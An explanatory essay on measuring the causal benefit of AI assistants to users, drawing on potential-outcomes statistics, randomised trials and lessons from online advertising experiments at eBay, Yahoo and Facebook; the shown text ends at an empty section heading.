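# Measuring whether AI assistants cause benefit to their users

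## What does it mean for an AI assistant to help someone?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language and can draft, explain, advise, write code or carry out a task. Measuring whether it benefits its users means comparing what happens to them when they use it with what would have happened without it. The methods for this come from statistics, medicine and economics, and most are decades older than AI assistants.

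Suppose a woman contests a parking fine with a letter drafted by an AI assistant, and the council cancels the fine. She is grateful and gives the conversation a high rating. But she might have written a decent letter herself, found a template online, or asked her brother for help, and the council might have cancelled the fine anyway. In that case, the assistant saved her some time but made no difference to the fine. She would probably be about as grateful whether or not the assistant changed the outcome, and the company's record of the conversation would be identical.

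### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Let Y be 1 if the council cancels her fine and 0 if it does not. Statisticians write Y(1) for the value of Y if she uses the assistant and Y(0) for its value if she does not. The assistant's causal effect on her fine is Y(1) − Y(0). If the council would have cancelled the fine anyway, the effect is 1 − 1 = 0, however good the letter was.

When a user works with an assistant, we can observe her outcome with it, Y(1), but not the counterfactual Y(0), the outcome she would have had without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He also insisted that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Without the assistant" could mean a web search, a call to her brother or giving up, and each of these has its own Y(0).

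People still make confident causal judgements every day, and Holland explains why some of them are sound. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off feels sure of having seen both outcomes. That confidence assumes that the room would respond the same way at either moment and that the first flick does not affect the second. Neither assumption holds when a person repeats a task. Someone who has written one letter appealing a fine writes the next one better, and the council will not decide the same fine twice from a fresh start. Trying a task once without help and once with it therefore seldom settles whether the help benefited that person.

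Another way to fill the gap is to model what would have happened without the assistant. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools. For each step that a user handed to the tool, it estimates the sequence of steps an average person would have needed to do it by hand. This gives a reasoned guess at the work the tool replaced, but a particular user may differ from the average. The woman with the parking fine, for example, may be a solicitor, who might have needed fewer steps.

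### What a comparison of users and non-users contains

The obvious remedy is to compare people who use the assistant with people who do not. Let D be 1 for those who chose to use it and 0 for the rest, and let E[… | D=1] mean the average among users. The naive comparison is then:

E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]

Both averages are observable, since users reveal their Y(1) and non-users their Y(0). Now subtract, and add straight back, the quantity nobody can observe: how the users would have done without the assistant, E[Y(0) | D=1]. The total stays the same, but it falls into two parts:

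{E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=1]} + {E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]}

The first bracket is the average effect of the assistant on the people who use it. The second is selection bias, the gap between users and non-users that would exist even if the assistant had no effect. Holland derives a similar split by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. That assumption is unnecessary if the first bracket is defined as the effect on users alone, as it is in the statistics text *Selection Problem*.

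Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose users finish 80% of their tasks and non-users finish 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points, and a company might well advertise it. Suppose also that the users are a capable and motivated lot who would have finished 70% on their own. Then:

80 − 50 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 50) = 10 + 20

The assistant caused 10 points of the 30-point gap between users, at 80, and non-users, at 50. The other 20 points are selection, because the users would have reached 70 without the assistant. But that 70 never appears in any data set. An analyst with the company's records sees only the 80 and the 50, which are equally consistent with an effect of 30 points, no effect, or harm.

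Even the ten-point gain is an average that can hide harm to some users. Out of 100 users with one task each, the assistant might have helped ten users succeed who would otherwise have failed, and harmed no one. Or it might have helped thirty such users and misled twenty who would have succeeded alone. The 80 who succeeded therefore include between 50 and 70 who would have succeeded anyway, though all 80 have the same reason to feel grateful.

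Selection can also make something useful look useless. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the textbook Causal Inference: The Mixtape, gives a hypothetical example of ten cancer patients and a perfect doctor who knows how long each would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and who always picks the better treatment. Surgery gives the patients who have it an average of 4.4 extra years. Yet they live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so comparing the two groups makes surgery look 0.4 years worse. The surgery patients would have lived only 2.6 years on chemotherapy, 4.8 fewer than the patients who received it, and this selection bias outweighs the gain. Similarly, if people turn to an assistant mainly when they are stuck, their results could look poor beside those of people who never needed to ask, even if the assistant helped.

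The perfect doctor example also shows that we need to specify whose effect we are measuring. Surgery would have shortened the chemotherapy patients' lives by an average of 3.2 years, and its average effect across all ten patients is a gain of only 0.6 years. Likewise, an assistant's effect on its present users may differ from its effect on people who don't use it yet.

### What random assignment does

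In a randomised trial, chance decides who, or which task, gets the assistant. Chance is unrelated to a person's skill or motivation, or to how hard the task is. The people who get the assistant and the people who do not would therefore have done equally well without it, on average, so the second bracket is zero.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the more capable half of a population finishes 70% of tasks alone and the other half finishes 50%. Random assignment puts roughly equal shares of each half into both groups, so both groups would finish about 60% without help. If the assistant adds ten percentage points for everyone, the group that has it will finish about 70% and the other group about 60%, and that ten-point difference is the assistant's effect.

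Random assignment recovers the true effect only on average. When the Mixtape chapter's ten patients are shuffled between surgery and chemotherapy 10,000 times, the mean difference is 0.59 years, against a true effect of 0.6. A single shuffle of ten people can give a very different result. The perfect doctor's allocation, one of the 252 possible, gives −0.4 years. Larger groups shrink this error. The 1954 field trial of the Salk polio vaccine, which the chapter also recounts, needed about 400,000 children because polio was rare. There were 33 cases among 200,745 vaccinated children and 115 among 201,229 who received a placebo. The trial could show that the vaccine reduced polio even though no one could tell which children it had protected.

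Randomisation supports causal conclusions only about what was randomly assigned. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week experiment on chatbot use by Fang and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned people to different modes and types of conversation, which had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, heavy use may have made people worse off, or people who were already doing badly may have talked to the chatbot more.

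Random assignment doesn't determine who volunteers for a trial, either. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in February that more and more software developers were declining to join its trial because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably biased its estimate of the speed-up downwards, since the trial lost people who expected to miss the tools. Other trials go wrong after they start, because participants in the control group secretly use an assistant or the company updates the model halfway through. These defects matter, but they are easier to look for than the missing 70%.

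### Whether the assistant caused the change, and whether the change is good

So far Y has stood for whatever outcome the investigator chose to measure, but that choice needs to be justified. A study's design can establish whether the assistant caused a change in Y. Whether the change benefits the user depends on which outcome was chosen, and randomisation can't settle that.

A study can establish cause and effect soundly but choose a poor measure of benefit, or the other way round. Imagine a company that gives a random half of its users a chattier version of its assistant and finds that they send a fifth more messages. The trial leaves little doubt that the chattier version caused the extra messages, but it doesn't show whether anyone is better off for sending them. Now imagine a hospital that compares correct diagnoses by doctors who chose to use an assistant with those by doctors who did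 not. Correct diagnoses are the right thing to count, but the doctors who chose the assistant may simply be better doctors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, calls a sound causal estimate on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question". It holds that strength in one respect does not make up for weakness in the other.

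Choosing which outcome to measure is hard. For the parking fine, one could count the cancellation, the hour saved, the worry avoided or whether she could write the next letter by herself, and the assistant might help with some of these and not others. Convenient measures tend to miss all of them. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that an assistant can raise scores through fluent or lengthy prose without any improvement in the skill the scores were meant to measure. *What Social Media Teaches Us* distinguishes system behavior, such as repeated endorsement, from changes in use, such as more frequent advice-seeking, and from outcomes for the user, such as lower satisfaction with human relationships. It treats none of these as a substitute for another, and asks researchers to specify which changes would count as adverse, and why.

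The main kinds of evidence, which include engagement tests and holdouts, differ on these two questions. An engagement test (firms usually call it an A/B test) gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares how much they use it. A holdout withholds a product, or a set of changes to it, from a random group of users but not from the rest. Collis notes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and measure the changes' combined effect over a longer time by keeping a holdout group that sees none of them.

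| Evidence | Did the assistant cause the change? | Is the change a benefit? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Unknown: they contain no one who went without | Seldom clear: they show the request and the reply, rarely what came of them |
| Ratings and self-estimates | Unknown: the user has to guess Y(0) | Partly: they capture approval, which may or may not follow the result |
| Engagement tests | Yes, for the difference between two versions | Unknown: messages and return visits are proxies |
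| Randomised outcome trials | Yes, for the people and tasks in the trial | Yes, if the measure is something the users want |
| Holdouts | Yes, for people who already use the product | Depends on what the investigator measures |

The data in the top rows is plentiful and costs little to collect, and firms have it by default. Advertisers once relied on similar records to judge their ads, until companies such as eBay ran experiments and found that much of the ads' apparent effect disappeared.

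### Why a benchmark score answers neither question

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions on which developers score a model's answers. The scores are good for comparing models, but the tests don't involve a user. Y(1) is what a person achieves with the assistant, which depends on what they ask, which answers they believe and whether they notice mistakes. Y(0) is what the person achieves without it. A benchmark instead measures how well the model performs alone on tasks that a test-writer chose. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, conclude from earlier research that benchmarks alone poorly predict effects in use, especially on economically or strategically important tasks.

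*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) compares a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone as three separate decision-making systems. In the paper's trial, a judge saw a computer-generated risk score before ruling on bail in a randomly selected set of cases. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model made them worse. The judge was given a risk score rather than a conversational assistant, but with either tool, measuring how accurately people decide with help requires observing them as they use it.

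### The trouble with "uplift"

Much of the research on these questions goes under the name "uplift", but the word has no settled meaning, and *Principles and Guidelines* collects conflicting uses of it. The research institute RAND uses it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses "uplift studies" to mean research on how far AI could help bad actors carry out harmful tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also uses the word in this misuse sense when it proposes that developers monitor "harmful capability uplift" before a release. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. In marketing and machine learning, "uplift modelling" is a technique for predicting which individuals will respond most to a treatment.

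The word "uplift" also implies that the effect is positive. Paskov and colleagues use "human uplift study" because it is the field's term, but they concede in a footnote that it is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. A "causal effect" can be positive, negative or zero.

This confusion also affects workplace measurements. In the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview (a report of the model's test results), Anthropic wrote that technical staff had put their "productivity uplift" at around four times, relative to no AI assistance. The figure came from a survey, and no one worked without AI for comparison. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the figure could mean several things. It could be how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to do equally well, or how many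 times more staff the company would need. It could also be how much longer last week's work would have taken by hand, which is likely to be a bigger number because people with an assistant take on small jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood's low-confidence guess for Anthropic, using the first meaning, is about 1.55.

Other figures depend just as much on the definition. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, respondents reported a median threefold change in their speed and a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred a "researcher uplift" of more than two from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The inference depends on a line of code being worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

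*Principles and Guidelines* suggests testing all such claims by trying to restate each as a sentence saying that, in a given population, assignment to an assistant changed a named human outcome by a stated amount, compared with a stated alternative, over a stated period. Anthropic's fourfold figure has a population and an alternative, but it doesn't come from assigning people to an assistant, and its outcome is the staff's own impression of how productive they were.

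## What did experiments reveal about advertising that ordinary measurement had missed?

A company that pays for an ad wants to know how many people bought something because of it. It can count the people who saw the ad and then bought, but not how many of them would have bought anyway. Anyone measuring what an AI assistant does for its users lacks the same information, Y(0). Online advertisers have worked on this problem for longer, with large budgets and very detailed records. Over the past two decades, some of them have checked their usual methods against randomised experiments and often found those methods badly wrong.

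### How ads got the credit

The standard method is attribution, which credits a sale to an ad because the customer encountered the ad first. Online records make this easy. A firm pays a search engine for each click on its ad and can follow the person who clicked through to the checkout. eBay credited its Google ads with everything a person bought within 24 hours of clicking one (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014, *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*).

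When a customer sees several ads before buying, the advertiser needs a rule for dividing credit for the sale. The most common rule gives it all to the last ad clicked. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, quote another that gives 40% each to the first and last ads and splits the remaining 20% among those in between. Both rules credit the whole sale to ads, even if the customer would have bought without seeing any of them.

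Other analysts compared people who saw an ad with people who did not. In 2008 the president of comScore, a large supplier of advertising data, called this comparison "straightforward" and reported improvements of as much as 300% among people who had seen the ads. Lewis and colleagues remark that if ads worked that well, companies would be advertising far too little.

The white paper *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) uses an invented jewellery campaign to show how differences between groups of people can be mistaken for effects of ads. Among people who never saw the ads, 0.02% bought the jewellery, compared with 0.9% of those who saw an ad without clicking and 2.8% of those who clicked. The marketing team concludes that the ads work and that clicking works even better. But almost everyone who did not see the ads was a man, while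 most of those who did were women, and the people who clicked were about six times as likely to belong to the company's loyalty club as the people who didn't.

An advertising platform tries to show each ad to the people most likely to buy, so it learns within days that women buy this jewellery and stops showing the ads to men. The better the platform does this, the more the people who see an ad differ from those who don't, and the larger the selection bias.

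### What happened when eBay turned its ads off

The eBay experiments began with the ads that seemed least likely to matter, those shown for search terms containing eBay's own name, which marketers call brand keywords. Someone who types "ebay shoes" is almost certainly going to eBay already, and a free link to eBay usually appears just below the paid one. In March 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but kept buying them on Google, which gave the researchers a comparison.

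After eBay stopped its ads on Microsoft's search engine, clicks to eBay from that engine were 5.6% lower, but some of the drop was seasonal. Blake and colleagues used traffic from the other search engines to adjust for the season and found a loss of about 0.5%. People who would have clicked the ad had clicked the free link instead. Blake and colleagues write that free results captured 99.5% of the forgone clicks, but the missing 0.5% is a share of all clicks, and they put the loss at about 1.5% of paid clicks in a footnote. Either way, eBay had been paying for visits it could have had for free. A follow-up on Google that July found a 3% fall in traffic but had no comparison group. A German test with a comparison group confirmed the main result.

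This may apply only to people already looking for eBay. Someone who searches for "used gibson les paul" wants a guitar and may not have thought of eBay, so an ad could win a sale that eBay would otherwise miss. eBay had bids on over 100 million words and phrases. To test those that did not include its name, the researchers used a Google feature that let advertisers set bids by region. For 60 days they stopped these ads in 68 of the 210 American media markets, covering about 30% of eBay's US traffic. They drew the candidate regions at random, then used an algorithm to split them into two sets with similar sales histories. The assignment was not purely random, but sales in the two sets had followed the same trend before the test.

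The analysis compared the change in sales in regions where the ads stopped with the change over the same period in regions where they continued. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between regions and of nationwide changes in sales. Sales credited to the ads under eBay's 24-hour rule fell by more than 72% in the regions where the ads stopped, but the ads had added only 0.66% to total sales, too little to distinguish from zero.

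The researchers also estimated the return on investment that eBay would have calculated without the experiment. They used a regression, a standard statistical method, to measure how revenue had varied with ad spending before the test. The estimated return was above 4,100%, or above 1,400% with controls for region and date (1,632% in the paper's detailed table). The return measured in the experiment was minus 63%.

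That last figure is easy to reconstruct. eBay kept its real accounts confidential, so the researchers used public sources, which suggested annual US revenue of about $2,881 million and spending on search ads of about $51 million. If the ads raised revenue by 0.66%, the revenue they caused was:

2,881 × 0.0066 / 1.0066 ≈ $18.9 million

Dividing by the cost gives the return:

18.9 / 51 − 1 ≈ −0.63

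eBay got back about 37 cents for every dollar it spent on the ads, a return of minus 63%. The 95% confidence interval runs from minus 124% to minus 3%, and a return below minus 100% would mean that the ads reduced sales. To break even, the ads would have had to raise revenue by about 1.8%. The result is therefore consistent with the ads having no effect on sales, and it narrowly rules out that they paid for themselves.

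The regression was so far off because firms pay for search ads by the click. eBay's ad spending rose whenever more people who wanted to shop there searched. Those same people also raised its sales, so spending and sales moved together.

### The customers who did respond

The ads did work on some people. They brought in new users, and they increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. The effect was close to zero for people who had bought three or more items, and for recent customers. It grew with the time since a person's last purchase, and was large for those who hadn't bought anything in over a year. Blake and colleagues think that the ads worked by giving people information. An occasional visitor can learn from an ad that eBay sells guitars, which a regular customer already knows.

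eBay still spent most of the money on regular customers, because it paid for each click and they search a lot and click on whatever link is handy. Even people who bought more than 50 times a year made about 4% of their purchases after clicking an ad. Attribution made the ads look most successful with these customers, since they clicked and then reliably bought. A manager who used those figures to decide where to spend more would have moved money away from the only people the ads were influencing.

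Even an experiment would have misled eBay about the value of its search ads if it had measured only clicks. When eBay stopped the ads that did not use its name, other clicks replaced fewer than half of the paid clicks it lost, so many of those paid clicks would not have happened without the ads. Researchers at Google had already reported that this was true of 89% of paid search clicks. But the extra clicks brought almost no extra sales. Shoppers often go back and forth between Google and eBay several times in one sitting, so a lost click need not mean a lost visit. For every 1% fall in visits that began with an ad, visits from free search rose by 0.5% and visits from people who went straight to eBay's address rose by 0.23%.

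eBay's test avoided this because it counted total sales, whatever route the buyer had taken. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains why that matters in a holdout. If the ads matter, the holdout group buys less in total. If they only divert sales from one route to another, the total stays the same and the measured effect is zero.

### Busy days look like successful ads

Experiments at Yahoo show why comparing people with their own past behaviour can fail to correct for selection, even though a person's tastes change little from one day to the next. Lewis and colleagues first published these experiments in 2011 and describe them again in their 2015 review.

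A national brand advertised on Yahoo's website for one day. People who saw the ad made about twice as many searches related to the brand that day as they did on the days around it. Without a control group, this would look like a triumph. But Yahoo had shown an unrelated ad to a randomly chosen control group, and their searches for the brand jumped by nearly as much. The ad's true effect was an increase of 5.1%. (Blake and colleagues, citing the 2011 paper, give 5.4%, and add that a conventional regression had put the increase somewhere between 871% and 1,198%.)

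The researchers named this problem activity bias. People have to be online to see an online ad, and on days when they are online a lot they do more of everything, including searching, shopping and signing up for things. The ad and the outcome therefore tend to fall on the same day even if neither affects the other.

In a second test, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, watched a video promoting Yahoo. Their use of Yahoo rose sharply that day, but so did that of a control group who had watched a political ad. The video's real effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The remaining test measured whether people opened an account with an online stockbroker that advertised on Yahoo's finance pages. People who saw irrelevant ads were also much more likely to open an account that day than on other days.

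When an experiment is impossible, Lewis and colleagues suggest a rough check of the measurement method by applying it to an outcome the ad could not plausibly affect. If a film advertisement also appears to increase searches for "car rental", the method is picking up people's general online activity rather than the ad's effect. They warn that the check can fail when the platform chose the audience for its recent behaviour.

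Heavy browsing can also make ads look less effective than they are. In a 2007 experiment, Lewis and Reiley matched about 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer to their Yahoo accounts and kept a random 19% from seeing the retailer's ads. Sales were nearly 5% higher in the group eligible for the ads, although the researchers could distinguish this from zero only after they also used purchases from before the campaign. When they ignored the control group and instead compared customers who had seen the ads with customers who had not, the ads appeared to reduce sales by three times as much as they had really increased them. The customers who browsed Yahoo most tended to buy less from this retailer, with or without ads.

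Crediting the ads only with purchases that followed a click would also have understated this campaign's effect. The researchers estimate that 93% of the effect came through purchases in physical shops, and 78% through people who saw the ads and never clicked. Analysts therefore cannot correct for the usual methods' exaggeration by lowering every figure, because some are already too low.

### Five thousand facts about each person

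An analyst who knows enough about each person might still avoid these failures by comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't but were otherwise like them in every way that matters. Facebook was a good place to try this because it had both detailed data and experiments to check the answers against.

To test an ad campaign, Facebook randomly divides the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. Advertisers compete in an automatic auction for each ad space on a user's page. When the advertiser running the test wins a space on a control-group user's page, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead. People in the control group therefore see what they would have seen without the campaign, which may well be a rival's ad.

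Some people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't log in or because other advertisers bid more. The difference between the full test and control groups is the intention-to-treat effect, which here is the average effect of being eligible to see the ad. In an example from the 2016 white paper by Gordon and colleagues, 0.8% of the control group and 1.2% of the test group make a purchase. If only half of the test group saw the ad, that half must account for the whole difference of 0.4 percentage points, so the effect on the people who saw it is 0.8 points.

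The journal version of that white paper, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), covers 15 experiments with 500 million user observations. The researchers set aside the control groups, estimated each ad's effect with several standard methods, and compared these estimates with the experimental results. The methods usually overestimated the effect and occasionally underestimated it badly, according to one of the researchers in the publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *How measurable is online advertising?* (2019). In half of the studies, the estimated percentage increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three regardless of method, according to a summary by Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava (2023).

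Fifteen experiments is a small sample, and better methods and data might have given more accurate results. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) therefore repeated the exercise on 663 experiments, with more than 5,000 features for each user. These included age, number of friends, interests, recent activity, past purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's own prediction of whether the person would respond to the ad.

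Propensity matching, one of the two methods tried, uses each person's features to predict their probability of seeing the ad. The analyst groups people into bands with similar predictions, compares those who saw the ad with those who did not within each band, and averages the results across bands. For example, a person who saw the ad and had a predicted 70% chance of seeing it is compared with people who had about the same predicted chance but did not see it.

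Double machine learning uses one model to predict from the features whether a person will see the ad, and another to predict whether the person will buy. The analyst subtracts each prediction from what actually happened and compares the differences. If people who saw the ad more often than predicted also bought more often than predicted, the analyst attributes the extra purchases to the ad. The analyst fits the models on one set of people and makes the predictions for another, so that the predictions can't rely on memorised answers.

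Both methods depend on the same assumption. Let D be 1 for people who saw the ad and 0 for people who did not, and let X stand for the recorded features. The assumption is that, without the ad, the two groups would have behaved alike once their features are the same:

E[Y(0) | D=1, X] = E[Y(0) | D=0, X]

If this holds, selection bias is zero among people with the same X. Nobody can check whether it holds from the records alone, because they never contain Y(0) for the people who saw the ad, but the experiments make a check possible. The table gives the median percentage increase at three stages on the way to a purchase.

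| Stage | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning was the better of the two methods, but its median estimate for the late stage was still almost five times the experimental median. The relative error was largest for the outcome advertisers care about most.

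Gordon and colleagues think the problem was more with the data than with the models. Whether a person sees an ad depends on whether the ad enters a particular auction, whether it wins, and whether the page then displays it. Each of these depends on who else is bidding at that moment and on predictions that the platform keeps updating. Facebook did not store all this for later analysis, which would be very expensive with billions of auctions a day. Many of the features came from a snapshot taken on the Sunday before the campaign. If someone starts shopping for a tent on Wednesday, the platform may respond by showing tent ads, but the snapshot still shows no interest in camping. A model can't adjust for that interest without a record of it, even if it has five thousand other facts about the person.

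The methods did somewhat better for campaigns aimed at a broad new audience than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. That fits the explanation, because people who have already visited a shop's website are more likely to buy from it whatever ads they see.

### How far the results carry over

Experiments have shown that advertising can work. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) analysed 432 experiments with ads that Google had placed on other companies' websites. The median campaign increased visits to the advertiser's site by 17%, across the 347 experiments that measured visits. It increased conversions (purchases, sign-ups or whatever else the advertiser wanted) by 8%, across the 184 that measured those. The effects on conversions varied widely, with the middle 90% of results ranging from a fall of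 8.9% to a rise of 83.4%. These advertisers chose to run experiments, so they may not be typical.

eBay was also an unusual case. It was famous, its free links ranked highly, and rivals seldom advertised on its name. Gordon, Jerath and colleagues (2020), in their review *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*, describe a similar test at Edmunds.com, a company whose free links did not rank as well. It lost half of its paid traffic when it stopped advertising on its own name. They also cite research on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which found that rivals could poach many other retailers' customers when those retailers stopped buying ads on their own names. How much an ad adds depends on what people find when it is gone, and that varies from firm to firm.

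These experiments measured only short-term effects. eBay's test lasted 60 days, and Lewis and colleagues recommend counting sales for only one to four weeks, because each further week adds as much random variation as the one before but usually less effect. An ad that slowly built loyalty over years could therefore look useless. Blake and colleagues accept that they could have missed long-term benefits but doubt that these were large, because eBay spent most of the money on people who already knew it well. In the Google experiments, Johnson and colleagues found that the median campaign brought in no additional visitors in the four weeks after it ended, although the average effect was slightly positive.

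The eBay result got plenty of press coverage. Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, estimate that 11% of firms in eBay's position, with no rivals advertising on their names, stopped buying ads on those names in response. But they found no increase in experimenting. Firms copied eBay's decision without running their own experiments, which might have given different results.

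Attribution also remains in use. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) still treats it as the everyday tool because experiments are too costly, slow and noisy to cover every decision, and uses experiments to correct it. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes a system that combines attribution with randomised trials. Another possible reason for attribution's continued use is financial incentives. Blake and colleagues point out that ad sellers, publishers and analytics firms all benefit when advertisers spend more, and inflated estimates of returns encourage them to do so.

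### Self-selection, activity bias and substitution

Three mechanisms account for most of these errors, and each can arise with an AI assistant. One is self-selection, which concerns who uses a product. eBay's regular customers clicked eBay's ads, and the jewellery company's loyal customers clicked that company's ads. People also choose whether to use an assistant, and more data about them may not be enough to correct for that choice. The reason one student opens an assistant the night before an exam and another doesn't is probably at least as hard to record as the state of an ad auction.

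Activity bias arises because a person's use of an assistant and their other activity can rise and fall together from day to day. Even perfect knowledge of that person's abilities and habits would not remove it. A programmer in the middle of a productive day may ask an assistant more questions and also finish more work. Heavy use would then coincide with high output even if every answer had been worthless.

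Substitution concerns what people would have done without the ad or the assistant. eBay's records accurately showed that customers clicked the ad and then bought, but they could not show that most of these customers would have reached eBay another way. The record of the parking-fine conversation has the same gap. It shows that the assistant drafted the letter, but not whether a template or the woman's brother would have served her just as well.

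## Can usage records show how much an assistant helps?

AI companies keep detailed records of what people ask their assistants and how the assistants reply. Employers and market-research firms have records of what people do before and after those conversations. Researchers have used such data to study how much time assistants save, whether programmers finish more work with them and whether heavy users become lonelier. In nearly all of this research, people chose when to use the assistant, so self-selection, activity bias and substitution can distort the results, as they distorted measurements of how well ads work.

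### When people choose when to ask

In a March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used its assistant Claude for longer were more likely to get a successful response. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that people with at least six months' experience still did better than newer users after Anthropic adjusted for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case. This may be because people learn to use the assistant better, as Anthropic thinks. But people who get poor answers in their first weeks may give up, in which case the six-month users would do better than newcomers even if nobody had learned anything. Early customers may also have been more skilled from the start. Adjusting for the type of task doesn't remove either of these forms of self-selection.

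Activity bias appears in a study of Microsoft's engineers, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). The researchers counted merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a team has accepted into its shared code. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used a coding agent on three days than in their own weeks without one, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used it on five or more days. Comparing each engineer only with himself or herself cancels out differences in skill. But a week with fewer meetings leaves more time both to use the agent and to finish code, and the researchers treat the pattern as an association.

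The best evidence on substitution comes from people's browsing at home. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) estimates that when households adopted ChatGPT, they mostly cut back on sites that a chatbot can replace, such as search engines and news. Many of their ChatGPT questions would therefore have gone to a search engine, which might have answered them more slowly or less well. At Microsoft, the alternative was often another AI tool, because engineers could already use GitHub Copilot in their code editors for years before the newer agents arrived.

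### Where an assistant differs from an ad

An assistant can have a much larger effect on a task than an ad has on a purchase. In the Facebook experiments, the median effect on late-stage outcomes such as buying was 5%, so a moderate selection bias was enough to hide it. If a woman who knows no Portuguese gets a usable translation of a contract in two minutes, differences between users and non-users can't plausibly explain that, and a control group would add little. The records are much less useful for finding out whether she went on to negotiate a better contract or was better off a year later. Many other things influence those outcomes, and the assistant's effect on them may be as small as an ad's effect on a purchase.

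Selection can also make an assistant look worse than it is, if people bring it their hardest tasks. Suppose that easy bugs take an hour to fix by hand, hard ones take six, and the assistant cuts the time for any bug by a third. A programmer who uses it only for hard bugs spends four hours on each bug with the assistant and one hour on each bug without it. Her records make a helpful tool look like a fourfold slowdown. (In METR's late-2025 trial, selection probably hid some of the benefit too.)

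An ad platform consistently targets likely buyers, so an analyst can at least guess the direction of the bias. But a person's reasons for opening an assistant change from one task to the next. In the morning, a programmer may give it dull work she could easily do herself, and in the afternoon, a problem she has been unable to solve. An analyst with only the logs would not know whether to adjust an estimate of the assistant's benefit up or down.

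### Four weeks with a chatbot

The difference between what researchers assign and what people choose is especially clear in a trial by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use of it.

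Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the random assignment could show whether one kind of chatbot conversation was better than another, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

The first version of the paper appeared in March 2025 with a joint summary, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. The summary described several differences between the conditions. For example, voice was associated with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse outcomes when they used it for long periods each day. In the paper's October 2025 revision, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had only about 109 people, so the trial could have missed small effects.

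The revised paper reports that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they had chosen how much to use it. A participant's relationship might end in the second week. By the fourth week, he might be lonelier, see fewer friends, and talk to the chatbot more because his evenings are empty. His data would contribute to the association even if the chatbot had no effect on him or had cheered him up.

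Adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start, as the researchers did in their first version, is worthwhile but doesn't solve this problem. It can remove differences that the opening questionnaire picked up, but not changes that happened during the month or anything the short questionnaire missed. People also used the chatbot for an average of only a little over five minutes a day, which makes it somewhat harder to believe that the chatbot caused most of the harm. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab state that the links with usage are "not causal".

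Following people for longer helps to establish what came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may in turn have made them lonelier. Both effects could be real, but a slow decline in someone's health or marriage could also produce the two trends. Randomising who uses a chatbot is a cleaner approach. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, report no significant effect on people's social health and relationships over 21 days, though that may be too short for an effect to appear.

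### Asking a model how long the work would have taken

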